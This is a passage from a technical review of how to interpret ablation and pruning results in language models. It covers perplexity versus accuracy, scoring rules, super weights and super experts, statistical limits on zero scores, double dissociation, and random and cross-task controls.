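*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) attributes the disagreement to option scoring, which depends only on how the options rank. If an ablation divides the probability of every option by 10, the loss on each rises by log 10, or about 2.3, but the model's answer stays the same.

How strongly perplexity correlates with accuracy depends on the benchmark. Across compressed models, *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation* reports correlations ranging from 0.77 on HellaSwag to 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, which is close to what perplexity measures, so its stronger correlation is unsurprising.

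Comparisons also depend on how researchers choose which layers to remove. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) compared seven search procedures for layer pruning. When the procedures aimed to keep perplexity low, those that reached lower perplexity tended to have higher accuracy. When they aimed to preserve the correct answer's lead on a task, lower perplexity tended to go with lower accuracy in all six settings. The paper treats this as a general trend rather than statistical evidence because each comparison included only seven procedures.

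Accuracy can also collapse while perplexity barely changes. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) cites the LLM-KICK benchmark, in which some pruned models lost over 97% of their accuracy on factual questions while their perplexity stayed reasonable. The pruning deleted individual weights in a regular pattern, so the effect may differ in size when whole components are ablated. The same mismatch could still occur, because facts take up few of the tokens in ordinary text and so contribute little to an average over all tokens.

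The same problem arises in written mathematics. If an ablation lowers the probability of one crucial digit in a 200-token solution from 90% to 10% and changes nothing else, the total loss rises by log 9, or about 2.2. The average loss therefore rises by only 0.011, and perplexity by about 1%. But if tokens are sampled from the model's probabilities, the model now writes the correct digit only one time in ten.

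Probability measures taken inside the network may not track task drops either. Borobia and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured the change in the next-token probabilities that they could read from the residual stream at that layer. This change barely correlated with the drop on MMLU and ARC-Challenge in either model (−0.07 in Qwen and about 0 in Falcon). A simpler measure, how much a layer changed the residual stream relative to the stream's size, correlated better, at 0.55 and 0.27. They computed these internal measures on only 512 tokens of text.

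Perplexity is therefore useful for comparing ablations after accuracy has reached chance, and for detecting damage too mild to change any answers. It is a poor substitute for testing whether the ablated model can still do a task. When two accuracies are similar and well above chance, counting the individual answers that changed is more informative. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) reports how often each compressed model gives the same answer as the original model, and how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These measures can reveal changes that cancel out in the net score.

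### Which tokens the loss covers

For a multi-step task, researchers can measure the loss on the final answer or on the reasoning that leads to it. Mishra compared the two in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, using GSM8K and four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When the models could see the written reasoning, their loss on the answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, so they typically gave each token a probability above 99.6%. The reasoning already states the answer, so the model only has to copy it. Removing the reasoning raised the loss by 1.24 to 1.65.

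A loss so close to zero can barely fall, and it rises only if an ablation damages copying. An ablated model that could no longer do arithmetic might still copy "1,344" from a correct solution in its context. Its loss on the answer would stay as low as before, even though it would fail the problem if it had to write the solution itself.

To see whether this matters in practice, Mishra ranked attention heads by how much mean-ablating each one raised the loss, then pruned the lowest-ranked heads. One ranking used the answer tokens and the other used the reasoning tokens. Each model lost the same number of heads under both rankings, about 12% to 13% of the total in the 1.5-billion-parameter models. Compared with ranking by reasoning tokens, ranking by answer tokens left GSM8K accuracy 27.6 points lower in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 32.2 points lower in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Accuracy was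 lower with the answer-token ranking in all five runs for each model, and each run used different sample problems to rank the heads.

Loss on the reasoning tokens is a better guide, but it doesn't always match accuracy. In the DeepSeek model, the pruning that lowered accuracy more also raised the reasoning loss more, by 3.18. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version with accuracy 20.5 points lower had a slightly lower reasoning loss, by 0.35. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because Mishra ran only three trials and the 95% interval for the accuracy gap runs from −7.4 to 38.4 points. In the other 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy gap was only about 1 point and had the same sign as the gap in loss.

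Mishra recommends judging pruned reasoning models by accuracy. For ablation, it makes sense to measure the loss on reasoning tokens as well, since it can still reveal further damage after accuracy has fallen to zero. Researchers can also measure the loss on a written solution's digits separately from the loss on its ordinary words, so that averaging doesn't hide a few failed calculations.

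## What does a score near zero mean?

A GSM8K score near zero means the scoring software almost never found a right answer in the ablated model's output. Several kinds of damage can cause this, so in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra draws no conclusion from the two single-head removals that cut accuracy from over 60% to below 3%. The models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and its 7-billion-parameter version, each tested on 500 problems.

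Mishra's ranking of heads by answer-token loss supports the choice of this head. One head accounted for 97% of the total effect in the smaller model and 99.6% in the larger one, and it was the same head on every sample of problems.

Removing three random early-layer heads, one at a time, as a comparison gave different results in the two models. In the smaller model, two of the removals raised accuracy slightly and the third lowered it by 3.2 points. In the larger model, one of the three lowered accuracy by 45.4 points, so the chosen head may not be unusual there.

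Three draws are too few to show how common such heads are. If one early head in ten did this much damage, three random draws would miss all of them 73% of the time. Twenty draws, the most Mishra suggests for each band of layers, would still miss them all 12% of the time.

Mishra also did not separate bad reasoning from unreadable output. The models could write at most 1,024 tokens, so some solutions may have been cut off before they were finished. Pruning can make this more likely by lengthening solutions, as Jing and colleagues found it did with the same 7-billion-parameter model.

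### What can produce a zero

| Cause | What the outputs look like | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Complete, readable solutions with wrong steps | The model also fails short tests of that skill |
| General breakdown | Repetition or gibberish on most prompts | Scores collapse on most tasks with written answers |
| Missed answer | The right answer in a form that the software doesn't recognise | Another extraction rule gives a much higher score |
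| Length limit | Sensible text that stops before the answer | A higher limit raises the score |
| Off-distribution disruption | Wrong steps or gibberish | The score recovers with another replacement value |
| Systematic error | Readable answers that are wrong in the same way | On multiple choice, the score is well below chance |

Several of these causes can act together. For example, a model that repeats itself will also reach the length limit, but raising the limit won't help. The outputs alone don't show whether wrong steps come from missing information or from off-distribution values that later layers can't handle. Distinguishing the two requires repeating the ablation with a different replacement value.

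### Why zero on multiple choice is worse than guessing

Suppose an ablation removes everything a model knows about the answers to a set of four-option questions. The model may still prefer some letters to others. Write q for how often it picks each letter and r for the share of questions on which that letter is right. If its choices have nothing to do with the right answers, its expected score is

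q(A)·r(A) + q(B)·r(B) + q(C)·r(C) + q(D)·r(D)

When each letter is right on a quarter of the questions, a guessing model's expected score is 25%, however often it picks each letter. With an uneven answer key it might be 20%, but it won't be zero on any ordinary test. The probability that a guessing model gets 100 questions in a row wrong is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

Losing information therefore can't explain a score of zero under option scoring. The model's choices must still depend on the right answer, but in a way that avoids it. Pythia-2.8B scored 0% on the three-way sports question because resample ablation always supplied another player's sport. On a task with two options, the answers of a model that is always wrong contain as much information as those of a model that is always right, since reversing them would give a score of 100%.

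If the model has to write its answer, a simpler explanation for a score near zero may be that most of its outputs contain no answer. The chance level applies only to outputs that contain one. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random in 20% of its outputs and gives no answer in the rest will score about 5%.

### Right answers that the software misses

*LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (Shomali, Victor and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the extraction rule can matter by scoring the same GSM8K outputs in two ways. The strict rule looks for the answer in a set form, such as "The answer is" followed by a number. The flexible rule accepts a number found elsewhere in the text.

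Shomali and colleagues set individual weights to zero, a finer intervention than ablating a head or a layer. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its inputs, once on GSM8K problems and once on ordinary reading questions. In each layer, they listed the top-scoring fraction of weights for each kind of text and removed those that were only on the mathematics list. The table gives Qwen3-4B's percentage scores on 200 problems in English. The ablated scores are calculated from the relative changes that Shomali and colleagues report, averaged over three runs. The comparison text was questions from RACE, a multiple-choice reading test.

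| Fraction of weights on each list | Strict score | Flexible score |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 73.5 | 81.5 |
| 0.000001 | 57.5 | 76.5 |
| 0.00001 | 87.7 | 85.3 |
| 0.0001 | 74.5 | 68.7 |
| 0.001 | 64.5 | 36.3 |
| 0.005 | 16.8 | 7.8 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The lightest removal lowered the score by 16 points under the strict scoring rule but only 5 under the flexible one, so most of the apparent loss probably came from changes in the form of the answers. The strict score also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 7 points.

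Removing somewhat more weights, about 16,000 in all, raised the strict score above that of the intact model. Shomali and colleagues read the outputs and attribute the increase mainly to presentation. The model had begun to copy the style of the worked examples in the prompt, and its solutions were shorter, so the length limit cut off fewer of them. The intact model's 73.5% therefore understates its ability, which shows that extraction problems can lower a baseline score as well as an ablated one.

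At a fraction of 0.001, the flexible score is much lower than the strict one. This may be because a flexible rule can pick up the wrong number if the model keeps writing after its answer. The same problem could explain why the intact model scored 68.5% on German problems under the strict rule but only 40.0% under the flexible one. Neither rule consistently gives the higher score, so the outputs on which they disagree are worth reading.

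Both scores are about 2% in the last row, so the collapse probably didn't happen because the extraction rules missed answers. The length limit could still explain it. Shomali and colleagues allowed only 150 tokens for English solutions, so the model may have been cut off before it reached an answer.

Scoring rules can also make a higher score look like a gain in ability. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemma 2 2B assign labels to online comments. Rewriting the prompt with an automatic method called GEPA improved the score when the labels had to be in a prescribed order. Most of that gain disappeared when the scoring ignored order. Two other methods, which train extra input vectors instead of rewriting the prompt, kept their gains under both rules.

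Formatting errors can also lower scores on coding tasks. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing certain layers of Mistral caused it to write malformed markers around blocks of code. Test software that uses these markers to find the program may then mark a correct program as failed without running it.

Counting readable outputs gives a rough estimate of how much such failures matter. The format-success rate is the share of outputs from which the software can extract an answer, right or wrong. If f is this rate and g is the accuracy on those outputs alone, then

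score = f × g

When Mishra removed many heads from the 1.5-billion-parameter models, using the ranking based on answer tokens, the format-success rate (the share of outputs that were readable) fell to between 56% and 64%, and accuracy fell nearly to zero. The intact models' accuracies were 63% and 74%. If the pruned models had stayed that accurate on their readable outputs, they would still have scored at least 35%, so most of their readable answers must have been wrong. With the ranking based on reasoning tokens, over 97% of outputs were readable after the same number of removals, so almost all of the lost accuracy came from wrong answers.

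A high format-success rate is weaker evidence when the extraction rule accepts any number. Text that repeats "17 divides" forever contains a number too.

### General breakdown from a tiny removal

Removing a very small part of a model can make its output incoherent. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that setting just one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero makes the model produce gibberish. Its accuracy falls to the level of guessing, and its perplexity rises by orders of magnitude. According to Apple's *The Super Weight*, earlier research had found that about 0.01% of the weights were critical, which is still hundreds of thousands of weights in a large model.

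Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on two sizes of the language model OLMo. Zeroing the super weights multiplied perplexity by 3,663 in OLMo-1B and by about 4,400 in OLMo-7B, where it rose from 9.59 to 42,024. On the multiple-choice benchmark ARC-Easy, OLMo-1B fell from 60.7% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. OLMo-7B fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, keeping about 73% of its margin over guessing even though it could barely predict ordinary text.

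Subramanian and colleagues point out that a model can still choose the likeliest of four fixed answers after heavy damage to its ability to write. A researcher who saw only that ARC-Easy score would therefore think the damage was moderate. If a model damaged in this way also scored near zero on a test with written answers, the two results together would look like a selective loss of reasoning.

A weight's size doesn't identify it as a super weight, since zeroing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect. Super weights matter because they consistently create extremely large values inside the network. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights were associated with the largest of these values on all 1,000 text samples that Subramanian and colleagues tried.

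Something similar happens in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a small part of the network called a router picks a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three "super experts" among the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one in each of three early layers. The researchers made the model skip these experts whenever the router picked them and, for comparison, made it skip randomly chosen experts instead. The table gives scores in per cent.

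| Mode | Task | Intact | Without three super experts | Without three random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Thinking | MATH-500 | 88.0 | 1.4 | 89.0 |
| Thinking | HumanEval | 43.9 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Thinking | GPQA Diamond | 61.6 | 18.7 | 61.6 |
| Non-thinking | GSM8K | 89.6 | 42.4 | 89.8 |
| Non-thinking | MMLU | 77.8 | 56.0 | 77.8 |
| Non-thinking | HellaSwag | 59.6 | 39.3 | 59.5 |
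| Non-thinking | ARC-Easy | 79.5 | 76.1 | 79.5 |

The AIME and MATH-500 scores don't establish that these three experts do the mathematics. Su and colleagues read the MATH-500 outputs and found repetitive text in nearly every one, running on to the length limit. They conclude that the model has entirely lost its ability to reason. The outputs support the narrower claim that the model can't stop repeating itself, which would give it a score of zero even if it could still reason.

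In the non-thinking mode, where the model doesn't write long reasoning before it answers, it kept 47% of its GSM8K score after the same removal. It kept 59% of its margin above chance on MMLU and 41% on HellaSwag, so mathematics wasn't clearly the worst affected task. Su and colleagues' view that mathematical reasoning is especially vulnerable depends partly on comparing GSM8K with multiple-choice scores that include points from guessing.

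They trace the damage to a mechanism that every task uses. The super experts produce a few enormous values in the residual stream at the first token of the text. Attention heads in later layers then give that token, called an attention sink, much of their weight, even when it means little. Without the super experts, the weight on the first token fell by about 90%. A head's weights always add up to 1, so the lost weight went to other tokens, which changed what the heads added to the stream throughout the text.

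A model that has to write out its answers can score below chance if it sometimes fails to reach one. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions with four options, chance is 25%. Qwen fell to 18.7%, and DeepSeek-R1, another mixture-of-experts model, fell from 71.5% to 5.1% when Su and colleagues removed its ten super experts. If the models guessed whenever they reached an answer, these scores would mean that Qwen answered about 75% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 20%.

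DeepSeek-R1 also shows that low perplexity doesn't rule out a breakdown. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, but its scores on AIME and a programming test fell to zero. OLMo-7B still had a respectable multiple-choice score even though its perplexity got much worse. A researcher would have to read the models' output to recognise the breakdown in both.

The random controls in this experiment were correctly matched in number, and they barely changed any score. They show that the super experts are exceptional, but not that they are exceptional for mathematics in particular. Such controls are also unlikely to reveal that a model has super experts, because a random draw of three experts from 6,144 would include one of Qwen's super experts only about 0.15% of the time.

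### The accuracy cliff

As a model loses more heads, its accuracy on reasoning problems often falls unevenly. In Mishra's experiments, it stayed near the intact model's level and then dropped sharply, probably in part because Mishra removed the heads with the lowest measured importance first.

When accuracy drops sharply as heads are removed, it is hard to compare two ways of choosing which heads to remove. Suppose that after ten removals one method leaves a model with 60% accuracy and another leaves it with 59%, and that after eighty both leave it with 2%. We would learn little from either comparison, even if the first method is far better at forty removals.

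Mishra set a rule in advance to deal with this. Of the different numbers of heads removed in testing, at least one had to leave the model with between 25% and 50% of its original accuracy. For a model that starts at 62.7%, that is a score between 15.7% and 31.4%. Mishra compared methods only after this rule was met, at the number of removed heads where accuracy had fallen to half of the original.

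The experiment covered two models trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model and two ordinary instruction-following models of matching sizes. Mishra located each model's halfway point on 150 GSM8K problems by removing heads in the order of the reasoning-token ranking. The two 1.5-billion-parameter models reached it after losing 40 and 44 of their 336 heads, and both 7-billion-parameter models reached it after losing 118 of 784. The first measurements of the smaller models fell on either side of the required range, so Mishra had to remove heads one at a time to find it.

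Mishra used more than 500 other problems to compare rankings at these points. The choice of sample solutions for ranking the heads affected the results more than the choice of test problems, so the repeated runs with fresh samples matter.

The rule keeps the scores for only one of the two methods from falling to near zero. At the halfway point, the answer-token ranking had already reduced the smaller models' scores nearly to zero. The gaps of 27.6 and 32.2 points between the rankings are therefore close to the largest that the test could have shown. They are good evidence that the reasoning-token ranking is better, but the true difference may be larger. A third ranking, based on the size of each head's weights, also reduced scores to zero or nearly zero in all four models, so the experiment can't show whether it or the answer-token ranking does more damage.

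### Following the whole decline

In graded ablation, researchers remove components step by step and record the result each time. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used it in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* to study how Llama3-70B completes simple patterns of random words. For example, after "cat dog cat" and "pen sun pen", the model should continue "key map" with "key". If the examples had been "cat dog dog" and "pen sun sun", the right answer would be "map". The intact model gets 95% of such problems right.

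Yang and colleagues proposed that three groups of heads solve the task in sequence. Heads in early layers mark each word as an A or a B according to its place in the pattern. Heads in the middle layers predict whether A or B comes next, and later heads retrieve the matching word. To find the heads in each group, the researchers copied a head's output from one prompt into another and measured how far the model's output shifted towards the answer they expected.

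They then ablated the highest-scoring heads, adding one head at a time until none remained. At each step they recorded the probability of the right word on 20 prompts they had not used to choose the heads. As a control, they instead ablated the lowest-scoring head from the same layer for each head on the list. The probability fell quickly to zero when they removed the high-scoring heads. In the control, it fell to zero only after they had removed almost every head in the model.

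Both curves reach zero, so the endpoint alone would have shown no difference between the groups. The groups differ in how soon their curves get there. Matching the layers rules out the explanation that the high-scoring heads happen to be in sensitive layers.

However, the control used the heads with the lowest scores, which are likely to matter less than randomly chosen heads from the same layers, so random heads would probably have given a smaller contrast. A falling probability also doesn't show what the model would have written instead. If the probability moved from "key" to "map", the model would have lost only the rule for choosing between the right two words, whereas a move to unrelated words would mean broader damage. Recording the probability of both words would distinguish these cases.

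### What a count of zero can rule out

A score of exactly zero on a sample doesn't prove that the model can never solve such a problem. If its true success rate is p, the probability that it fails all n problems is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on the rates that remain plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Problems, none solved | Highest plausible success rate |
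|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

These are one-sided 95% limits. The usual two-sided method gives slightly higher limits, about 3.6% for 100 problems and 7.1% for 50. Both methods treat the problems as a random sample of the kind of problem being tested. Repeated attempts at the same 30 problems don't count as new problems.

This uncertainty matters more when the baseline is low. In Su and colleagues' experiment, the ablated model solved none of the 30 problems of AIME 2024, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 9.5%. A drop from 80% to 9.5% would still be a collapse, but if the intact model had scored only 10%, the ablation might have done almost no damage.

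GSM8K scores also seem to level off slightly above zero. In the Qwen3-4B experiment by Shomali and colleagues, the strict score was 2.0% at a fraction of 0.01 and stayed between 1.5% and 2.0% as the fraction rose to 0.15, perhaps because a few answers are easy to get right by chance. The scores after Mishra's single-head removals, 2.6% and 1.4%, are about this low, so the difference between them is no reason to think one model was more badly damaged than the other.

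### Checks, in order

The first two checks need little more than the saved outputs, and they can make the others unnecessary.

1. Read the outputs of both the ablated and the intact model. Twenty of each are enough to notice any failure that affects half of them. Repetition, missing answers and solutions that stop halfway are usually obvious.
2. Measure the format-success rate, and count empty, repetitive and cut-off outputs separately. Score the outputs again with a different extraction rule, and run the cut-off ones again with a higher limit. If the score recovers, the ablation mainly changed how the model presents its answers or how long it takes to reach them.
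3. Measure the accuracy of individual steps. It helps to give the ablated model a correct partial solution and score only the next step, so that its own earlier mistakes can't interfere. The first-token arithmetic test by Shrestha and colleagues goes further and asks for a single digit. Readable text with wrong steps, as in the ablated proofs of Nguyen and colleagues, points towards a lost skill.
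4. Measure the probability of the correct answer, which can keep falling after accuracy has reached zero. In a written solution, measure it on the reasoning tokens.
5. Try a milder ablation. Remove fewer components, or multiply a component's output by one half instead of removing it. Look for a setting that leaves 25% to 50% of the original accuracy, and make comparisons there.
6. Use another replacement value, such as the mean or a trained constant. If zeros give 0% accuracy and the mean gives 50%, much of the collapse came from the zeros or from the loss of the component's constant output.
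7. Ablate 10 to 20 random sets of the same size and kind, from the same band of layers. Report the worst of them as well as the average. In Mishra's larger model, the average damage of 14.9 points came almost entirely from one head.
8. Test other tasks, including at least one that requires a written answer but not the skill in question. Multiple choice alone isn't enough. When the GSM8K score of Qwen3-4B fell by 97%, its score on RACE fell by only 3%, which looks like selective damage to mathematics. But OLMo-7B kept most of its multiple-choice margin when it could barely predict text, so a stable RACE score doesn't show that a model can still write. A summary or a translation of about the same length as a GSM8K solution would be a better test.

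## Does a larger drop on one task show that a component is specialised for it?

A larger drop on one task doesn't by itself show that the ablated component is specialised for that task. The task may be harder, so that any damage to the model lowers its score more, or the component may matter to nearly everything the model does. To rule out these explanations, researchers have to compare several ablations on the same task and several tasks under the same ablation.

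### The same damage can cost a harder task more

Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly depends on a margin m, its ability minus the difficulty of the question, through the logistic curve:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A margin of 4 gives a score of 98%, and a margin of 1 gives 73%. The table shows the effects of two ablations, each of which lowers the model's ability by the same number of units on both tasks, so neither is specific to either task.

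| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 98% | 73% |
| Ablation A, a loss of 2 units | 88% (10 points lost) | 27% (46 points lost) |
| Ablation B, a loss of 6 units | 12% (86 points lost) | 1% (72 points lost) |

Ablation A seems to remove something the hard task needs. Ablation B seems to do the same for the easy task, but only because the hard task had fewer points to lose. Correcting for chance wouldn't help, because guessing scores zero on both tasks.

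One remedy is to make the easy task harder, for example with larger numbers or longer passages, until the intact model scores the same on both. Another is to convert scores into margins with log(p / (1 − p)), which gives a loss of 2 units on both tasks for ablation A. But real tasks may not follow the logistic curve, and the conversion is unreliable near 0% and 100%. On a test of 100 questions, going from 98 to 99 right answers raises the margin by 0.70, while going from 73 to 74 raises it by 0.05.

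It is often simpler to compare different ablations on the same task, since the difficulty is then constant.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they infer how the brain is organised from the effects of injuries. A patient who does badly on one task and well on another shows a single dissociation, but the failed task may just be harder. In a double dissociation, a second patient shows the reverse pattern. In the textbook example, people with Broca's aphasia, a language disorder, speak haltingly but understand speech comparatively well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but understand poorly.

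In ablation studies, a double dissociation means that removing component A lowers the score on task 1 more than removing component B does, while removing B lowers the score on task 2 more than removing A does. This rules out the possibility that both ablations only reduce a single shared resource, because then the ablation that reduced it more would give the lower score on both tasks.

The comparison has to use the scores left after ablation, because the number of points lost can be misleading. In the table above, ablating B leaves a lower score than ablating A on both tasks, so a single resource can explain the results. The points lost look like a double dissociation because ablating A lowers the score more on the hard task than on the easy one, while ablating B does the reverse.

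Both scores on each task also have to be above chance. In the experiment by Borobia and colleagues, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored higher on HellaSwag without standard attention than without linear attention, and the order was reversed on MMLU. But neither MMLU score was above chance, so the reversal is weak evidence about what the two kinds of layer do.

Even a genuine double dissociation doesn't show that the network has separate modules. In 1993, Plaut and Shallice produced crossed deficits by inflicting graded damage on small networks without separate modules, according to *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026).

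Two components can show a double dissociation even when both tasks use both of them. Suppose each task starts with a margin of 4. Component A contributes 3 units to task 1 and 1 unit to task 2, and component B does the opposite. Removing A lowers task 1 from 98% to 73% and task 2 only to 95%, and removing B gives the reverse. This result supports the claim that A matters more to task 1 than B does, but not the claim that A serves only task 1.

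Roll and colleagues applied the approach to five language models with about a billion parameters each. They zeroed between a quarter and all of one weight matrix in one layer, gave the model 20 prompts from a test for aphasia, and used another language model to label the symptoms in each response. Responses showed at least one symptom about equally often after damage to attention (56.8%) and to MLP blocks (59.4%).

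MLP damage led to more text that was vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage did more harm to fluency and word form. This difference remained when Roll and colleagues compared only ablations that had caused a similar number of symptoms, so it wasn't because one kind of damage was more severe. But it was small. The overall distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.7 percentage points, rising to about 8 when the whole matrix was set to zero. Attention and MLP blocks therefore have partly different functions in these models, but damage to either can produce the same symptoms.

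### What a random control adds

Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a matched random control, a random set of components of the same size and kind, and call the resulting measure necessity. With S for the circuit, C for the control and ∅ for no ablation, it is

necessity = (accuracy(M, C) − accuracy(M, S)) / accuracy(M, ∅)

If the intact model scores 90%, and accuracy falls to 70% after the control ablation and to 25% after removing the circuit, necessity is (70 − 25)/90, or 0.5. A value near zero can mean that neither ablation did much harm or that both were equally harmful, so it helps to report the three accuracies as well.

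Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) show how much a control can change the reading of a result. For *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they gave models short problems such as "A is True, B is False, (A and B) is", which the model had to complete with "True" or "False". They looked for the attention heads whose removal most reduced support for the right answer, then sorted these heads into three roles according to where they direct their attention:

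- Splitting heads attend to the commas that separate parts of the problem.
- Transmission heads gather information within one part and carry it to the end of that part.
- Fact-retrieval heads look back from the question to the stated truth values.

They then replaced the outputs of the top 8, 16, 32 or 64 heads in each role with their averages. The controls were random heads from outside the selected pool. The results differed greatly between models.

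In Qwen3-14B, removing 8 transmission heads lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 76.8%, and removing 64 lowered it to 57.4%. The probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong answer fell by 0.34 and 0.72, respectively. Removing the same numbers of random heads raised this difference slightly, by 0.02 and 0.04. The transmission heads therefore matter more than other heads for these problems.

Removing just 8 transmission heads from Mistral-7B lowered its accuracy from 99.4% to 45.2%. But Chen and colleagues report that accuracy also fell sharply when they removed random heads, so they describe the model as globally sensitive. Without this control, Mistral's drop would have looked like the strongest evidence for specialised logic heads.

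Llama-3.1-8B had little accuracy to lose. Removing 8 splitting heads, 8 transmission heads or the top heads from all three roles together lowered its accuracy from 60.2% to exactly 55.2% each time. The identical scores suggest that the damaged model gave the same answer to every question, and that 55.2% is the share of questions for which that answer is correct. The scores therefore can't show which role matters more in this model.

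These controls, like those of Li and Subramani, come only from components outside the selected set. The selection has already taken many of the most influential components, so the rest are likely to matter less than components drawn at random from the whole model. This makes it easier for the selected set to show a larger drop than the controls, and it makes the damage in Mistral more striking.

Testing whether components are specialised for one task requires a control made of components that are important for something else. A random control isn't enough, because removing the same components may also hurt other tasks more than removing random ones does. Removing Nguyen and colleagues' deduction heads, for instance, also hurt MMLU performance more than removing random heads did.

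### One task's circuit tested on another

Li and Subramani used circuits from other tasks as controls. The six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating true-or-false expressions, naming the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary and John, finding an object's colour in a short passage, and the two sets of ARC science questions. They tested five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3-4B.

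For each task they paired 1,000 prompts with altered versions that had different answers. They estimated how much each component would change the result if it took its value from the other prompt in the pair, and marked the top 10% of components for each prompt. The task's circuit consisted of the components in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts. They did this separately with two estimation methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients to avoid running a separate ablation for every component. Then they set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

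The specificity gap for task A is

gap = drop on A without A's own circuit − average drop on A without each other task's circuit

Every drop in the formula is measured on task A, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't create the gap. A gap near zero means the circuits of the other tasks are, on average, about as important to task A as its own.

Li and Subramani repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons instead of heads and MLP blocks. The table gives the results under zero ablation. Reuse is the share of a typical prompt's top 10% that belongs to the task's circuit.

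| Unit | Estimation method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

On most tasks, ablating the task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks did more harm than ablating random sets, which is the usual test. Average necessity was 0.56 for EAP-IG and 0.11 for RelP. But ablating another task's circuit did about as much harm as ablating the task's own. Someone who had studied only addition would have found a circuit that was stable across problems and important for getting the sum right, and might well have called it the addition circuit.

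Ablating the circuits does similar damage because they consist largely of the same parts. When EAP-IG is used to find the circuits, two tasks' circuits share on average 56% of their combined components. If the two circuits are the same size, about 72% of each is also in the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six circuits, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads is an attention sink, which puts 7.9 times as much weight on the first token as on the rest of the prompt.

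Earlier researchers found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for the recipient task also appear in its circuit for a task about coloured objects. They took this as a sign that the tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between the components used for addition and those used for science questions. A shared component may therefore just be something that every task needs.

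Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into the components both tasks used and those only one used, this time keeping only components that made the top 10% on every prompt. Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with an average of 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components did about as much harm elsewhere as on the task itself, or more. Whole circuits can therefore show a low average gap even when a smaller set of their components is fairly specific to one task.

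A gap near zero could also be a floor effect. If every circuit contains so many MLP blocks that ablating any of them brings scores down to the minimum, no difference can appear, so a milder ablation would be a better test.

The neuron results are almost the opposite. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing another task's, except on the recipient task, where accuracy didn't change. But these neurons make up only about 4% of the neurons that matter most on a typical prompt, so identifying them doesn't explain how the model does the task. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

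The two estimation methods produce very different circuits for a single task. These circuits overlap by only 23% on the same measure, compared with 56% for circuits from different tasks under EAP-IG. The contrast between large and small units appears with both methods, so it is more trustworthy than any individual circuit.

### Four kinds of task in larger models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested far more tasks in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. Their 46 tasks came from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about other people. The six models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters.

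Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, Han and colleagues selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They then replaced these neurons' values with those from the other prompt in the pair and tested the model on each of the other tasks, for a total of 2,070 combinations.

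| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All | 25.9% | 2.5% |

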